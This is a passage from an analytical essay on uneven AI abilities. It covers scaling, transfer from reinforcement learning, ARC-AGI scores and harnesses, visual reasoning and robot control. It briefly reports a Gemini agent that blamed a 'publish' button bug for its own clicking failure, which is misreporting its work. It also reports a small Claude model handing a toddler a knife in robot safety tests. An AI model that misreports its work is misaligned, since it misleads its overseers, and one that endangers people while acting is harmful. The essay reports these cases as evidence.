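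The difference between the two errors, however, has halved from 1.0 to 0.5. Gans's result is about ratios, and employers care more about whether the error is small enough. By his formulas, if the average error equals the largest error a user can accept, about 38% of tasks are too unreliable to hand over. Doubling the density cuts that to about 12%, and doubling it again to about 1%. The profile is still just as jagged by his measure, but this hardly matters because nearly all tasks are now reliable enough to hand over.

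Both that optimistic result and the pessimistic one depend on the assumption that scaling adds points at the same rate everywhere. If it did, the ratio between the errors in two subjects would never change, and Δβ in Held and colleagues' formula would always be zero. But Δβ was negative for the humanities, and it varied between kinds of English according to how many people write them online. Gans notes that real coverage differs between regions and that some regions could stay hard even at a very large scale. A region with no written examples would gain nothing from a doubling. The Georgetown grants portals that Toner describes might be such a region.

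The assumption that a model can only interpolate between answers it knows is also doubtful. Someone who has learned long multiplication can multiply numbers unlike any they have seen, and models sometimes learn general rules too. When they do, a few examples can correct their answers to a whole class of problems.

Gans also distinguishes adding points at random from putting them where they are most needed. A new point in the middle of a gap reduces the overall error in proportion to the square of the gap's length, so a point in a gap of 8 reduces it 16 times as much as one in a gap of 2. With the same number of points, perfectly even spacing would give half the average error of random spacing. Putting points where they are most needed does make the profile more even, and Gans finds that it becomes more valuable relative to further scaling as the model grows.

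### What a little targeted data can do

Renduchintala and Bhatia tried something very similar with grammar. Their model with 124 million parameters scored below chance on nine grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they replaced 1% of the training text with synthetic documents containing about 3,000 examples of it and retrained the model from scratch. Scores rose on eight of the nine patterns, by 12 to 49 points. Random synthetic text had no such effect.

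On the "herself" pattern, the score rose from 37.2% to 78.9%. Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters and more than 15 trillion words or word pieces of training text, scored 49.6%. About 30 examples raised the score to 72.3%, which looks much more like learning a rule than interpolating between known points. For unknown reasons, the score on the ninth pattern stayed below chance regardless of the number of examples.

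Karpathy explains GPT-4's chess the same way, but without a controlled comparison. OpenAI also changed much else after GPT-3.5, and outsiders can't retrain GPT-4 without the extra games. The grammar experiment shows that his explanation is plausible, at least for a narrow skill in a small model. It doesn't show how many narrow skills a job contains, or whether a developer would have to find and repair each one.

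### Whether reinforcement learning spreads

Weak skills would be much easier to fix if training on one skill improved others. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this with reinforcement learning. They trained copies of one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each. One copy was trained on competition mathematics and rewarded for correct final answers. Another was trained on open-ended conversation, and a separate model trained on human preferences scored its replies.

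| Test | Before training | After mathematics with checked answers | After conversation with a learned judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 43.4% | 43.4% | 49.0% |
| Conversation (Arena-Hard) | 26.5% | 64.2% | 79.4% |

Mathematics training added 24 points in programming, although the prompts contained almost no programming. But the last column shows that conversation training added just as much to programming, and nearly as much to mathematics, without using any correct answers, so the gain is not strong evidence of transfer. The base model could probably program better than it first appeared, and either kind of training brought the ability out. Yin and colleagues found that most of the gain on tests with right answers came from the first 1,000 prompts. Frontier models have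 already had far more reinforcement learning than that, so we can't expect them to make the same easy gain again.

Training with checked answers improved conversation much less than training with the learned judge, and a wider range of checkable questions did not help. General-Reasoner, a 2025 model that Yin and colleagues used for comparison, was trained on 230,000 questions from many subjects but scored 65.0% on the conversation test, almost the same as the copy trained only on mathematics. Verifiable rewards therefore somewhat improve a skill without right answers, but the gains soon reach a limit.

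The learned judge offers a way past that limit, which weakens the argument that skills like taste must lag because nobody can check them automatically. However, another AI model graded the conversation test. The advantage remained after Yin and colleagues controlled for length and formatting, but a model that scores well with both AI judges could still bore human readers.

Other experiments find that transfer is real but uneven. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained models in one of four domains and tested them in the other three. The paper calculates a minimum accuracy that each model should reach on new questions. In nine of the twelve pairings, that minimum was higher than the base model's. Training on mathematics helped in every other domain, and raised general reasoning by 25.9 points. Writing database queries was the most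 isolated skill, with a minimum accuracy below 13% after training on any other domain. Queries are easy to check, so this result casts doubt on the idea that training on one checkable skill improves all the others.

The training method also seems to matter. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model trained to find counterexamples to mathematical statements also did better on four standard mathematics tests. The improvement came from the reinforcement learning stage, not the earlier stage in which the model imitated worked examples. Similarly, Yin and colleagues found that training their model to imitate 5,000 mathematics solutions lowered its score on MATH500 from 71.6% to 65.8%.

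Transfer may extend beyond text. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a video model on mazes and two kinds of puzzle, then tested it on unfamiliar visual reasoning tasks. The trained model averaged 60.2%, compared with 26.2% for CogVideoX1.5, another model of the same size. If the trained model was not built from CogVideoX1.5, part of that gap could come from differences that existed before the training.

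Most of these experiments used models with about 4 or 5 billion parameters. A frontier model might transfer more from new training because it has more knowledge to draw on, or it might gain less because it has already had the training that produced the large gains in small models. Fable 5.2's improvement at controlling robots is some evidence for more transfer. The database queries suggest that even with more transfer, some skills would need their own training.

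Developers would first have to find those skills, and they may be able to automate the search. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to invent questions about photographs that another model would get wrong. The models they probed had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the study can't show which visual weaknesses survive scaling, but it does show how developers could look for weaknesses without waiting for users to report them. A third model marks the answers, so the search will miss any mistake that model can't recognise. When people checked the AI marking used in the evaluation, they agreed with 75% of its judgements about whether an answer was wrong.

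## Solving new kinds of problem

Training on one skill sometimes improves another, but some problems are unlike anything a model has practised. The best-known tests of such problems are the three ARC-AGI benchmarks, which the AI researcher François Chollet started in 2019 and the ARC Prize Foundation now runs. In these benchmarks, a problem is new if the test-taker has to work out its rule, from a few examples or by exploring, and if that rule should not be in the model's training data.

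An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each a "before" and an "after". In one public puzzle, each "before" grid is black except for a few single coloured cells. In the "after" grid, every blue cell has gained orange neighbours above, below and on either side, and every red cell has gained yellow ones at its four corners. Cells of other colours have not changed. The test-taker then gets a new "before" grid and has to produce the "after". The puzzle requires no knowledge of the world, and the next one has a different rule. People take about 30 seconds on average, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

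ARC-AGI-2 has the same format, but its puzzles combine several rules and take people about five minutes. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys. There are no instructions, so the player has to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning.

The games are also scored on efficiency. If people need *h* actions to finish a level and the model needs *a*, the model scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, so taking twice as many actions as people earns 25%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total, so a model that finished the first level of every such game as efficiently as people do, but no other levels, would score about 7%.

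### How long each version lasted

ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in one public game, six of ten testers completed all seven levels and one completed none. The average person is a more useful baseline. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48%, apparently on the public games, which are easier than the private ones.

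The LessWrong post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* puts the average human score on ARC-AGI-2 at 53% or lower, because on average about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each puzzle solved it. *H-ARC* (2024) reports an average human score of 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1, based on 948 people recruited online who had three attempts at each of the public evaluation puzzles they tried.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
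|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Average person | 64.2% | 53% or lower | about 48% |
| Best general AI model near release | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | under 5% | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| First AI score known to be above the average person | 75.7% (OpenAI's o3, December 2024) | 54% (Poetiq's system, December 2025) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the setup (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
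| Time from release | about 5 years | about 9 months | just over 5 months |
| Cost of that score | within a limit of $10,000 for the whole test | $30 a puzzle | about $475 or $342 a game |
| Best score by December 2026 | 98.5% (GPT-6 Astra) | 91.25% (Yi-Chia Chen's system) | 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2) or 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra), depending on the setup |

The early ARC-AGI-1 scores come from Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), and the 5% ceiling for early 2025 comes from the software company IntuitionLabs. ARC Prize (2025) verified the score of Poetiq, a startup whose system had Gemini 3 Pro revise its answers repeatedly. The December 2026 results for ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The comparisons with people are approximate because the human averages and the AI scores often come from different sets of puzzles.

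ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years mainly because general models stayed near zero for so long. GPT-4o still scored only 5% in 2024, and o3 reached 75.7% that December. Once models began to improve, they passed the average person in less than a year on all three versions. (Programs written specifically for the puzzles did better early on, and one reached about 20% in 2020.)

Developers greatly increased the computation they used for pre-training between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, but this hardly improved performance on ARC-AGI-1. Models improved much more once they learned to reason at length before answering. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, even the newest models in the spring of 2026 still did badly on ARC-AGI-1 without that reasoning.

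Three OpenAI releases show that models were also improving at mathematics over the same months. Around the release of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.4 scored 0.2% on the games, while its Pro version scored 38% on FrontierMath Tier 4. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the games and 83% on the mathematics test, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 97.6%. The gap between the two scores widened by the summer, then narrowed in September, when mathematics had few points left to gain. Over the six months, both scores rose by about 60 points, though corrections to the mathematics test account for some of its rise. The weak skill therefore improved about as much as one of the strongest, and perhaps more.

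Running a model on the games still costs more than paying a person to play them. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each. That is about 27 times what ARC Prize paid its human testers, who received about $12.78 for each game they attempted. But such costs can fall quickly. Within weeks of its $30 result on ARC-AGI-2, Poetiq used a newer model to reach 75% on the public puzzles for under $8 each, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

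### What the model could remember

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Many reports compare these scores, but Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the two models did not take the same test. They ran in different harnesses, the software that controls which tools a model can use and what it remembers.

The standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. It gave the model a record of its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, and cut the oldest moves once the record grew past 175,000 characters. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises a long record instead of cutting it off. With both settings on, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth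 as much text.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted settings like these as fair because OpenAI had not developed them for the benchmark and all its API users could use them. ARC Prize now reports scores with and without such settings. It still thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with only its own notes.

The settings seem closer to what people experience, since testers don't forget their reasoning between moves. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol was already fairly close to the average tester in July, so the original score of 7.8% made the weakness look much worse than it was. But the models also improved, as GPT-6 Astra scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol in the same standard harness.

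The standard harness still makes a large difference. In the December results, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with its developer's memory settings and 49.8% without them. Much of the remaining weakness therefore lies in keeping track of what the model has learned, and less of it in working out the rules.

### Whether developers trained for the format

These scores would be weaker evidence that models can solve new kinds of problem if developers had prepared their models for this kind of puzzle. Developers could have done this without seeing the test, by having a model invent and solve puzzles in the ARC format, checking the answers with a program, and training the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After millions of rounds, few rules in the test would be entirely new to the model.

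ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with the first two versions, whether or not anyone intended it. It gives models its puzzles as grids of numbers, each standing for a colour. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, although the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor ARC. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material, but ARC Prize does not know how much this helped. OpenAI had openly trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles.

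Cheap, specialised programs also do surprisingly well on ARC puzzles. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small model that trained for an hour and a half, only on ARC puzzles. Vakde notes that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. The same model scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger report a score of 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with a program that has no neural network and costs $0.000035 a puzzle. Neither system could do office work, so a moderate score on these puzzles is possible without any broad ability to handle new problems.

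Each new version of ARC-AGI has also reopened the gap between models and people. o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1 but scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, according to the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, though it may have run with less computation. People's average score fell only from 64% to roughly 53%. In 2026, models that could solve half of ARC-AGI-2 scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. As with GAIA, the designers chose tasks that current models do badly, which explains some of the drop, but a model that had fully learned to work out unfamiliar rules should not have dropped to 3% on harder puzzles in the same format.

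Scores on private test sets are evidence on the other side. ARC Prize keeps some puzzles "semi-private", showing them only to models it tests through their developers' servers. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) acknowledges that these could leak. Other puzzles are fully private, and contest entries have to solve them offline. Chen's 91.25% is on the fully private ones for ARC-AGI-2, so memorised answers cannot explain it, although Chen could still prepare the system for the format.

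For ARC-AGI-3, the designers released only 25 games and kept 110 private. The private games mostly use different mechanics from the public ones. GPT-6 Astra was scored on 55 of the private games, so practice on the public games would have helped it much less than practice on public puzzles helped earlier models.

A more direct test would alter the puzzles, for example by changing what the colours or keys do, and check whether scores fall. ARC Prize's report on GPT-6 Astra does not include one. The closest is an experiment from before the launch, in which ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses for three of the public games and then tried the harnesses on others. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Preparing for particular games therefore produces very uneven results, whereas GPT-6 Astra succeeded on nearly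 all of its 55 games with general-purpose settings.

That result does not look like the product of narrow preparation, but it could come from practice on thousands of invented games, and outsiders can't check whether OpenAI did that. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are therefore weak evidence that models have become good at solving new problems in general. ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence, because its private games differ more from anything the public has seen.

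The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If developers trained for the format, they can now bring a weak skill up to human level within about half a year, provided that a program can generate and score the practice tasks. That would be enough for many routine jobs, but not for the unexpected problems at work that nobody has practised and that won't come up again.

### Open mathematical problems

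Unsolved problems in mathematics are new in a stricter sense than any ARC puzzle, because training data can't contain an answer nobody has found. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks that had been open since the 1970s. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

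But these problems are of a familiar kind. The question is already stated precisely, the model has been trained on a great deal of related mathematics, and a proof can be checked. In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to find out what the question is. Much like Karpathy, ARC Prize argued in 2025 that reasoning models can reliably automate a task if their training covers its field well enough and they get verifiable feedback. Mathematics meets both conditions, but an unfamiliar game has no literature to train on and may give little useful feedback until the end of a level.

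This helps explain how GPT-5.6 Sol could settle a famous conjecture yet score 7.8% on games that members of the public can play. The harness is also part of the explanation. A model working on a proof can refer back to its earlier reasoning, but the standard harness for the games deleted the model's reasoning after every move. When the reasoning was kept, the model scored ten points below the average tester, which is much less puzzling.

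ARC Prize may also have underestimated what the two conditions allow. In December 2025 it described machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" as science fiction, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came eleven months later. According to Faisal, the organisers now describe the year's mathematical results as exhaustive work on problems that people had already formalised. They plan to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test what they call the "invention gap", with tasks that require a new idea.

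The distinction is reasonable but hard to apply to a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 160 years. Even if known ideas were enough, nobody had seen how to combine them.

However, the famous proofs are selected successes. GPT-6 Astra settled only 3% of the open problems in FrontierMath Erdős, and the rest get little attention. That rate is extraordinary in mathematics, where a checker can discard the failures, but it would be useless in a job that requires handling each new problem on the first try.

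### A solver that fails the easiest puzzle

A small experiment shows how a model can succeed on hard problems and fail on trivial ones. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Aatish Bhatia (2026) trained a language model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four frame until they are in order. Each training example listed a random starting board, followed by the moves a standard solving program made from it. After a million examples, the model solved 2,998 of 3,000 new boards. It had not memorised the solutions, since more than ten trillion boards are possible.

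Bhatia then gave the model a board one move from solved. It made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It failed in the same way on a board that was already in order. It was also confident, giving its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

The training examples explain the failure. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of being solved, so the million starting boards probably included none. The failure is still strange, because every solution passes through a position one move from the end, and the model had made that last move correctly in almost every test. But it had never seen such a position written out as a starting board. It had learned to continue solutions of the kind it was trained on, and tests on scrambled boards could not distinguish this from understanding the puzzle.

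The same model could support either side of the argument about ARC-AGI. It would look nearly perfect on a benchmark of random boards but score zero on a benchmark of easy ones. Adding some easy boards to the training data would probably fix the second result, but the retrained model might still fail on the next kind of board Bhatia thought of.

Frontier models are much less limited than Bhatia's, which learned from only one kind of example and couldn't think before it moved. During the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra kept notes on objects, coordinates and rules in a compact notation of its own. ARC Prize reports that in one run with full memory, it needed fewer actions than the typical human finisher on 96% of the levels. A model that was only continuing familiar solutions would be unlikely to do this in games with unfamiliar mechanics. The result is therefore good evidence that GPT-6 Astra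 can work out new rules, at least when the rules are fixed and there is a definite way to win, as in all of these games.

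## Spatial and visual reasoning

GPT-6 Astra could keep track of the ARC-AGI-3 games in written notes because their grids, unlike a photograph of a kitchen, convert easily into text. In tests of spatial and visual reasoning, a model has to read a clock, count how often two lines cross, identify which way a shape points, or predict what will happen next in a scene. Each problem in Epoch AI's *VPCT* shows a ball above some ramps, and the model has to predict which of three buckets the ball will fall into. Three volunteers got all 100 problems right.

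Models were bad at spatial and visual tasks long after they had become good at written exams. Toner points out that in 2024 the best models answered about half of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly but struggled to tell whether two lines crossed once or twice. She guessed that her three-year-old could learn to do this within a year.

Researchers still use the line test from *Vision language models are blind* (2024), in which a model counts how many times two bent lines cross. The answer is usually zero, one or two. *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026) explains that the drawings are so plain because a model can often guess what is in a photograph from the context, while two bent lines offer no such clues. In other parts of the test, the model has to name the letter inside a red circle or give the route of a coloured line on something like a subway map.

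Scores for the newest models on the line test are hard to find, but an equally basic test gives some idea of where models stood in July 2026. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) asked four models which way each of the 61 symbols on an eye chart pointed. In their fast modes, GPT got 97.0% right, Claude 76.3%, Grok 64.1% and Gemini 43.0%.

### Why images are hard for language models

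A language model works on a sequence of word pieces, so other software must first convert a picture into a similar form. In a common design, an encoder cuts the picture into small squares and turns each one into a list of numbers, which the model handles much like a word. The 2024 paper also tested whether models could count overlapping circles. In its smallest images, which were 384 pixels wide, the smallest circles were about 38 pixels across, so each would span only two or three squares if the squares were 16 pixels wide. Where circles overlap, several lines can run through one square, and its list of numbers has to record exactly where each one goes. The models could count circles that didn't touch, and the paper's hypothesis was that they have "blurry" vision and so can't trace one circle through another.

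Training adds to models' difficulty with spatial reasoning because captions and ordinary text often leave out spatial details. Many image encoders learn by matching pictures with captions, and a caption is much more likely to mention a clock than to give the angle of its hands. People also seldom write down where everything in a room is when anyone there can see it.

Photographs can also be one-sided, as when advertisers nearly always set watches to 10:10. *It's Always 10:10* (Cazzaniga, 2026) tested 52 image generators on pictures of three clocks. When the request named no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the pictures. When it gave three times in digits, the 20 current models got all three clocks right in 34% of their pictures. Describing the position of the hands in words did no better (30%), but adding a drawing of the correct dial raised the figure to 75%. These models draw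 clocks rather than read them, but the result fits the idea that words convey positions poorly.

A model that can't measure something in an image may estimate it from general knowledge of the world instead. *QuantiPhy*, a benchmark that tests how well models estimate the motion of objects, found that leading models relied heavily on such knowledge when they should have used the images. Their estimates are presumably accurate for a car moving at a normal speed but not for one moving unusually slowly.

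According to *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks*, models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip reaches the labels, but accuracy drops sharply when the tip stops short and the model has to extend the line. This makes a clock's short hour hand harder to read than its minute hand. The same fault would affect pressure gauges and speedometers, which matter more at work than clocks do.

### How fast the scores have risen

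Clock reading has the best record of change over time. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) recounts that Alek Safar launched ClockBench in September 2025 by giving 180 clock faces to 11 models and five people. People read 89.1% of them correctly and the best model 13.3%. The median error was three minutes for people and an hour for that model. The clocks are harder than ordinary ones because some show impossible times, which the reader has to notice. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reports that Grok 4 rejected 63.3% of the clocks as impossible, though only 37 of the 180 were.

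By the spring of 2026, GPT-5.4 read 50.6% of clock faces correctly, according to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index. By September, Illingworth found GPT-5.6 Sol at the top of the leaderboard with 66.7%, compared with 90.7% for people. He thinks the gap shrank because clock reading became a benchmark, each clock face has a right answer, and anyone can produce unlimited labelled examples. This explanation is similar to Karpathy's argument about verification and is plausible, but Illingworth is guessing about what the developers did.

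Practice is harder to arrange for *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of questions about things that a picture or short video implies but does not show. One question is which way the wind is blowing in a photograph of a striped flag. The correct answer is toward the camera, but Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all answered "from right to left" on each of three attempts. Elorian, an AI company that built the benchmark with Scale AI, picked examples that these models fail, but the models' overall scores are also low. People passed 93.1% of the 522 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra passed 53.6%. On the questions about physical and spatial logic, people passed 94.9% and GPT-6 Astra passed 53.6%.

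The scores differ a lot between models released within a few months of each other. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 30.0% of the whole benchmark, GPT-6 Sol passed 31.2%, and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 46.6%. Claude Opus 5 passed 30.5% and Opus 5.5 passed 44.6%.

Robotics has a longer series of results. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot-control benchmarks into one index, covering both language models and systems built only for robots. The last row of the table shows how many tasks from five of those benchmarks the best system could complete at least 80% of the time.

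| | People | Best AI system, 2025 | Best AI system, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading clocks (ClockBench) | about 90% | 13.3% (September) | 50.6% (spring), 66.7% (September) |
| Inferring what a scene implies (Humanity's Sixth Sense) | 93.1% | – | 53.6% (October) |
| Robot tasks completed reliably (Playground) | – | 17% (August) | 25% (August), 43% (November) |

Using a computer also depends partly on vision, since the model has to find things on a screen and click on them. Toner describes a Gemini model that was trying to sell T-shirts online in 2025. It said that technical bugs had made the "publish" button unresponsive, but it was failing to click in the right place. Stanford HAI reports that the best score on OSWorld rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, compared with 72.35% for people. A model can earn some of those points by typing commands instead of clicking, so OSWorld scores are weaker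 evidence about vision than the clock results.

### Better sight or better tools

Reasoning at length before answering helped greatly on ARC-AGI-1 but has done less for vision. On an early leaderboard for ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, the version of Qwen 3-VL that answers directly scored 39.4%, the best of any model at the time, while the version that reasons first scored 14.4%. GPT-5 scored 32.8% in its chat version and 11.1% with a high level of reasoning. On the eye charts, reasoning raised Grok's score from 64.1% to 96.6% and Gemini's from 43.0% to 64.4%, hardly changed Claude's, and lowered GPT's from 97.0% to 93.3%.

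One explanation is that more reasoning can correct a careless answer but can't restore a detail that the encoder lost. The models that led ClockBench in 2026 ran at high reasoning settings, so reasoning doesn't always hurt.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, without tools, on 544 very simple questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to get four closely related questions right every time. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the whole test. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in the spring, so the test was likely to overrepresent skills that models were bad at then. Even with that selection, it is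 fair to compare how much extra reasoning helped on vision and on text, and it helped far less on vision.

Tools can raise a model's score on visual tasks without improving its vision. A model can count line crossings by writing a program that finds the pixels of each colour and checks where they meet, or read a gauge by cropping and enlarging the photograph.

Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests models with such tools on questions about scientific images. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, answered 103 of the 161 questions (64%) correctly on all three attempts. The article also discusses models that interpret the images without native vision, so a good score on this kind of test does not necessarily mean that the model sees well. But tools do not fully replace vision. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used tools 3.6 times as often per question as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored only one point higher, 60% to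 59%, and models often got questions wrong after inspecting an image at length.

A clean way to test how much a model relies on an aid is to remove the aid and test the same model again. *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese news report from 华尔街见闻, describes such tests by the organisers of RoboColiseum, a robot simulation. Without depth measurements, the success rate at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%. Without a record of its earlier moves, GPT-6 Astra placed a block in a box in two of four layouts instead of all four. In the other two, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same failed move. Depth measurements therefore accounted for some of the success, though apparently not most of it, and part of what looked like spatial skill came from memory of earlier moves.

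A correct gauge reading is equally useful to an employer whether it comes from a program or from the model itself. The model's own ability matters when there is no time to write a program, or when nobody has noticed that the task needs one.

### Driving a humanoid robot

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) put frontier language models in control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models controlled the robot by writing and running code. For each of ten tasks, a model practised five times in different scenes and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes, each with a different room, lighting and layout.

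GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. GPT-6.2 Astra's successes were spread very unevenly across the tasks. It succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart that arrives on a conveyor, and walking to a goal without moving any packages. These four tasks accounted for 40 of its successes. It failed every attempt to load the washing machine, and no model got even one piece of laundry into the drum. Its other 21 successes came from 50 attempts at the remaining five tasks, which include carrying a box to a shelf, watering plants and putting a dish in the dishwasher. All the models together succeeded at the dishwasher task in five of 90 attempts.

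The successes show some spatial skill. To press the right piano key in an unfamiliar room, the model has to find the key through the camera and move a finger to it. But there is no human baseline, and the failures are hard to interpret because a model can see a shirt clearly and still be unable to pick it up.

RoboColiseum suggests that handling objects is often the bigger problem. The language models scored higher on spatial understanding than systems built for robots, but all four did worse than the best specialised system at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. In one test, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly and failed to lift it until the testers told it to hold the pot by the handles. That looks more like a gap in practical knowledge than in sight. However, all the models did worse when the testers added noise to the images or blocked part of the lens.

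Models' scores on robot tasks also depend on how they control the robot. Anthropic found in July 2026 that models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could navigate and handle objects when they supervised a pretrained controller. Since models control robots through code, the scores also partly measure programming skill. Across 21 language models, Playground found a rank correlation of 0.81 between scores on robot control and programming benchmarks.

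Some of the newest models no longer fit that pattern. In Playground's index, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark. GPT-6.2 Astra is 382 points above what its programming scores predict and Fable 5.2 is 190 above, and adding a measure of general ability to the prediction makes little difference. Playground believes the developers trained these models specifically for robots, though it admits that public results aren't yet enough to establish the cause. Gemini 4 Carbon, another recent model, is close to the old trend.

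If Playground is right, Fable 5.2's gains on untrained robot tasks may have come from targeted work whose benefits carried over to similar tasks. The gains would then be weaker evidence about whether spatial skill improves along with everything else.

Speed is a separate limit. In a benchmark on real robots that Playground tracks, the best language model completes one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in model use. At that speed, one copy of the model does only a small fraction of a human worker's work, no matter how good its vision is.

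### Compared with text-based reasoning

Over the past year, visual skill seems to have roughly kept pace with text-based reasoning. In the autumn of 2025, the best scores on ClockBench and FrontierMath Tier 4 were both about 13%. By the spring, GPT-5.4 had reached 50.6% on ClockBench, and its Pro version had reached 38% on FrontierMath Tier 4. By the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 66.7% on ClockBench and 83% on FrontierMath Tier 4. The mathematics score moved ahead partly because Epoch had corrected the test.

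Humanity's Sixth Sense shows a similar result for a broader skill. The score rose from 30.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 53.6% for GPT-6 Astra, a gain of 34% of the points GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. Of the six benchmarks compared earlier for these two models, only mathematics and scientific computing gained a larger share.

Even if models' visual reasoning improves as fast as their other skills, it is still far below people's. In October, the best model was wrong almost half the time on scenes that ordinary people understand at a glance. If the best ClockBench score keeps rising at the rate it did between the spring and September of 2026, it will reach the human level around the middle of 2027. It may happen sooner, because the September leaderboard predates GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2.

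Models that behave well in text may not do so when they have to act on what they see. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always acted safely in the written version. With the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and the small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The situations were designed to expose failures, so this rate is a poor guide to what would happen in real homes, but a lack of good judgment doesn't easily explain why the models did worse with the robot than in writing.

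Progress has also been too irregular to extrapolate with much confidence. On robot tasks that need precision, Playground measured no progress between August 2025 and August 2026. Over the next three months, the leading system's odds of beating a fixed rival rose 21-fold.

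## Staying coherent over long tasks

When testers removed GPT-6 Astra's record of its earlier moves, it picked up a block and then kept repeating the same failed move. Long office tasks also require a model to keep track of what it has done, but for hours or days. An agent that rebuilds a large program makes thousands of small decisions, and many of the later ones depend on what it learned at the start.

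### Why length makes a task harder

Small errors compound. If a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and a single failure ruins the result, the chance of completing the task is

P = pⁿ

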